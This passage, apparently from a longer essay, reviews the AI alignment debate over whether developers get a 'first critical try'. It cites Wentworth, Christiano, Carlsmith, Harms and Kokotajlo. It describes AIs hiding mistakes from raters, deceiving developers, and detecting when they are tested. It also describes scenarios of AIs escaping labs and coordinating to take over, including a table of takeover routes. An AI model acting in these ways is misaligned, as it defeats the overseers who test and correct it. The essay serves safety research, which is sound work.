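Wentworth thinks training on human ratings has the same effect. If raters consistently overlook a certain kind of mistake, training will favour answers with that mistake over answers with mistakes they notice. This can happen even if the AI isn't clever and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Companies also reward people for hiding problems, and Wentworth says humanity has survived this only because it is hard to wipe out a species with 20th-century technology.

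The manager could still ask the customers. Developers can likewise keep some checks out of training and use them only to look for hidden problems. In the loan experiment described earlier, researchers caught the hidden bias because they had designed the data themselves and knew what to look for.

Often nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. It works perfectly and the plans spread around the world, but nobody thought to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. Asking an AI for warnings doesn't necessarily help. He also imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI tells the lord the powder will explode, and another says the procedure is a ceremony for seeing distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them, and testing the first claim means mixing explosives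 at home on the instructions of an AI he may not be able to trust.

Results can also arrive too late. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a short laboratory test wouldn't have revealed the harm it did to people over decades. Countries learned from the error very slowly and eventually phased it out. They could still correct it because the harm built up gradually and didn't stop anyone from changing the fuel.

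Finally, people may not know what result they want. Wentworth borrows an example from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human ratings. An AI can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can measure whether he does, but it can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano feared that AI would get better at meeting measurable targets, such as fewer reported crimes, while people gradually lost control of what happened, and that there might never be a single failure for everyone to notice.

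### What developers can learn beforehand

Christiano is nonetheless one of the best-known critics of Yudkowsky's pessimism about experiments. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) accepts that there will be a first critical try, but rejects the idea that developers can't learn about alignment before it. Christiano says Yudkowsky often blurs the two claims. He expects ordinary research and development to provide a lot of feedback about which methods work. He is more worried about institutions, because nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds a more powerful system.

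Another researcher added that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers chances to catch them and improve their own methods.

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) distinguishes how bad a failure would be from how likely it is. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water could contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries about this because it almost never does. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated projects right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in similar but less dangerous situations. For example, two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back.

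Carlsmith also questions whether there has to be a critical try at all. He defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to, and considers four ways in which AIs could have one:

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | Carlsmith's view of whether people can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | That AI tries | Plausible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
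| Several AIs acting together | They all try, and they can coordinate | Harder, because people may need some of these AIs to restrain the others |
| Several AIs acting separately within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them isn't enough |
| Several AIs acting separately over a long time | They all seek power eventually | Easier, because people have time to deal with each one |

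Suppose one AI escapes from a laboratory and another escapes in a different country. People may have recovered from the first escape before the second begins if the two happen six months apart, but they may not recover from either if the two happen within a few days of each other.

This is a serious challenge to step 1, and it gives developers a practical goal of preventing any single AI from becoming strong enough to defeat everyone else. Yudkowsky replies that a plan in which AIs keep one another in check also has to work the first time. In *AGI Ruin*, he predicts that a group of superintelligences would cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Carlsmith is less certain of this, but he expects that if development continues unabated, some group of AIs will eventually be able to take over together. Restricting how they communicate might delay this.

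### Whether careful iteration is certain to fail

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Max Harms replies to Wentworth with an imaginary AI system called Yunna, roughly equivalent to a team of a thousand fast-thinking people with an IQ of 150. Its developers have trained it to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, but their training examples contain mistakes. Yunna thinks in readable text, and specialists inspect its internal workings and set traps for it. A wise and cautious person is in charge. Harms asks whether these people could improve Yunna step by step until it was fully corrigible.

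Both he and Wentworth think the attempt would probably fail, and Harms calls it reckless. But Wentworth is sure it would fail, while Harms is not. He gives rough probabilities of disaster from three sources: 25% from a jump in ability, 50% from deception or hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility is. If these are independent, the chance of success is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%.

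The result depends heavily on whether the dangers are independent. If they mostly occurred together, the chance of success could be as high as 30%, and if they mostly occurred in different cases, it could be zero. Harms describes the numbers as thinking aloud.

His underlying argument is that behaviour is some evidence of what is going on inside a mind. A teacher who gives a student new algebra problems, watches for cheating and asks for explanations can eventually be fairly confident that the student understands algebra. Developers could test an AI in similar ways, including when it seems to be unobserved.

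Wentworth answers that training on behaviour rewards an AI for looking as if it has searched its own mind for bad intentions, whether or not it has. He also thinks that when people use something easy to measure as a proxy for something hidden, they usually end up measuring something else.

That seems too strong as a general rule, because doctors use blood tests successfully all the time. But Wentworth's objection has more force for tests of takeover attempts, because nobody can check them against a series of real takeovers the way doctors can check a blood test against what later happens to patients. Harms also assumes a wise leader and no pressure from competitors, which makes his case easier than the one companies face.

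### How much carries over

Participants in the discussion under *Irretrievability* argued at length about whether critics had misrepresented Yudkowsky, but several ended up describing the disagreement similarly. All of them accept that developers can learn something from weak systems, but they disagree about whether it is enough. One participant compared this to an artist who wonders whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent. Telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer her question.

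The researcher who had suggested in 2022 that early deception would be clumsy now argued that each level of AI ability carries some risk of an irreversible catastrophe, but that work with weaker AIs can substantially reduce that risk. Developers can study the weaker AIs and use them to do research and strengthen society's defences. He thinks Yudkowsky's essay doesn't address the best reasons for expecting this work to help. Others agreed that the essay's historical examples can't show how much carries over from one AI to the next.

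A simple model shows why the amount matters so much. Suppose that a powerful AI could have m serious problems. Each appears in weaker systems with probability v, and if it does, the developers' solution works in the powerful system with probability h. A problem that doesn't appear beforehand turns out to be survivable with probability s. If the problems are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is

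(vh + (1 − v)s)^m.

With ten problems and s at 50%, someone who thinks 90% of problems appear early and 99% of solutions keep working calculates a 54% chance of survival. Someone who puts these figures at 50% and 95% calculates 4%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can both believe experiments are very useful and still reach opposite conclusions.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, added that a try can be more or less of a "first" one. It depends on how much the new situation differs from all the earlier ones. He expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI may help to build the next and any of them could turn out to be misaligned. If each try had a two-thirds chance of going well, the chance of getting through two would be

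(2/3)² ≈ 44%.

He considers the race between companies an even bigger problem, and puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if they continue as planned. In several of his group's war games, AIs told the people playing chief executives that they couldn't reliably align the next generation, and the chief executives went ahead anyway.

Kokotajlo's description also suggests two remedies. Very realistic tests would make the dangerous attempt less of a first try. Monitoring and several independent safeguards would make a failure less likely to be final.

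### How well the comparisons fit

These arguments rely on earlier failures resembling later ones. One participant in the discussion imagined scientists who fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, helps only if the smaller bombs would give some warning. The 2026 AI incidents did give some warning, since they happened while people could still stop the agents. This supports Christiano's expectation that at least some problems appear early. But the behaviour came back after repairs, as item 12 of *AGI Ruin* predicts for some problems.

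Correction also has to be faster than the damage. If people need a time d to notice a problem and a time r to fix it, and the damage becomes irreversible after a time T, they can recover only if

d + r < T.

In each of Yudkowsky's cases, a different part of this went wrong. NASA never detected the leak on Mars Observer. NASA knew it had lost Viking 1 but had no way to repair the spacecraft. France saw the invasion but couldn't respond in time. OpenAI responded slowly in 2026, and this was fast enough only because its agents couldn't do irreversible damage in that time. The company now responds faster, but more capable agents could also do damage faster.

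The spacecraft are a poor comparison in one respect, because their parts don't try to pass inspection, as an AI might. Kokotajlo asks us to imagine a spacecraft whose software always detects whether it is being tested, and may use that information in ways that engineers can't inspect. The German army is a closer match, since it could hide its plans. But AI developers can run the same model through a thousand simulations and examine its internals, which French commanders couldn't do with a German general. Developers still understand little of what they find.

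An AI that wants to take over also has a first critical try, because if people catch it, they can shut it down and study what it did. But it may get several attempts if nobody notices the early ones, and later AIs could learn from failed attempts.

### What would change each side's mind

Yudkowsky (2016) told Christiano he worried that they might not be able to test their disagreement before it was too late. If simple systems behaved badly, Christiano could say that better systems wouldn't, and if they behaved well, a pessimist could say that the real problems come later. To avoid this, both sides would have to make predictions before developers train the next model.

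Christiano's side should become more pessimistic if serious problems first appear fully developed, with no clumsy version in earlier models. It should also become more pessimistic if solutions that worked on one generation of models regularly fail on the next, or if models improve at recognising tests faster than developers improve at designing them.

Yudkowsky's side should become more optimistic if researchers repeatedly and correctly predict which problems much more capable models will have and which solutions will work on them. He says engineers succeed at projects that allow only one attempt by choosing designs that well-established science predicts will work. An aerospace engineer would refuse to build a contagious virus that stops ageing, because nobody has a good enough theory of how it would work. A theory that correctly predicted how new models behave should therefore persuade him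 more than a long record of models behaving well.

A good record would also take a long time to build. If a solution worked on ten generations of models in a row, its chance of failing on the next one could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. This estimate assumes the next generation differs from the last no more than the earlier ones did, which Yudkowsky doubts.

Researchers can get evidence about hidden faults sooner by planting some deliberately. One team could secretly train a model to have a harmful goal and conceal it, then ask another team to find the goal. If the second team kept succeeding as models became more capable, developers would have some reason to trust their inspections of models whose goals nobody knows. Worse results with each generation would be a reason to stop before building anything that could do irreversible harm.
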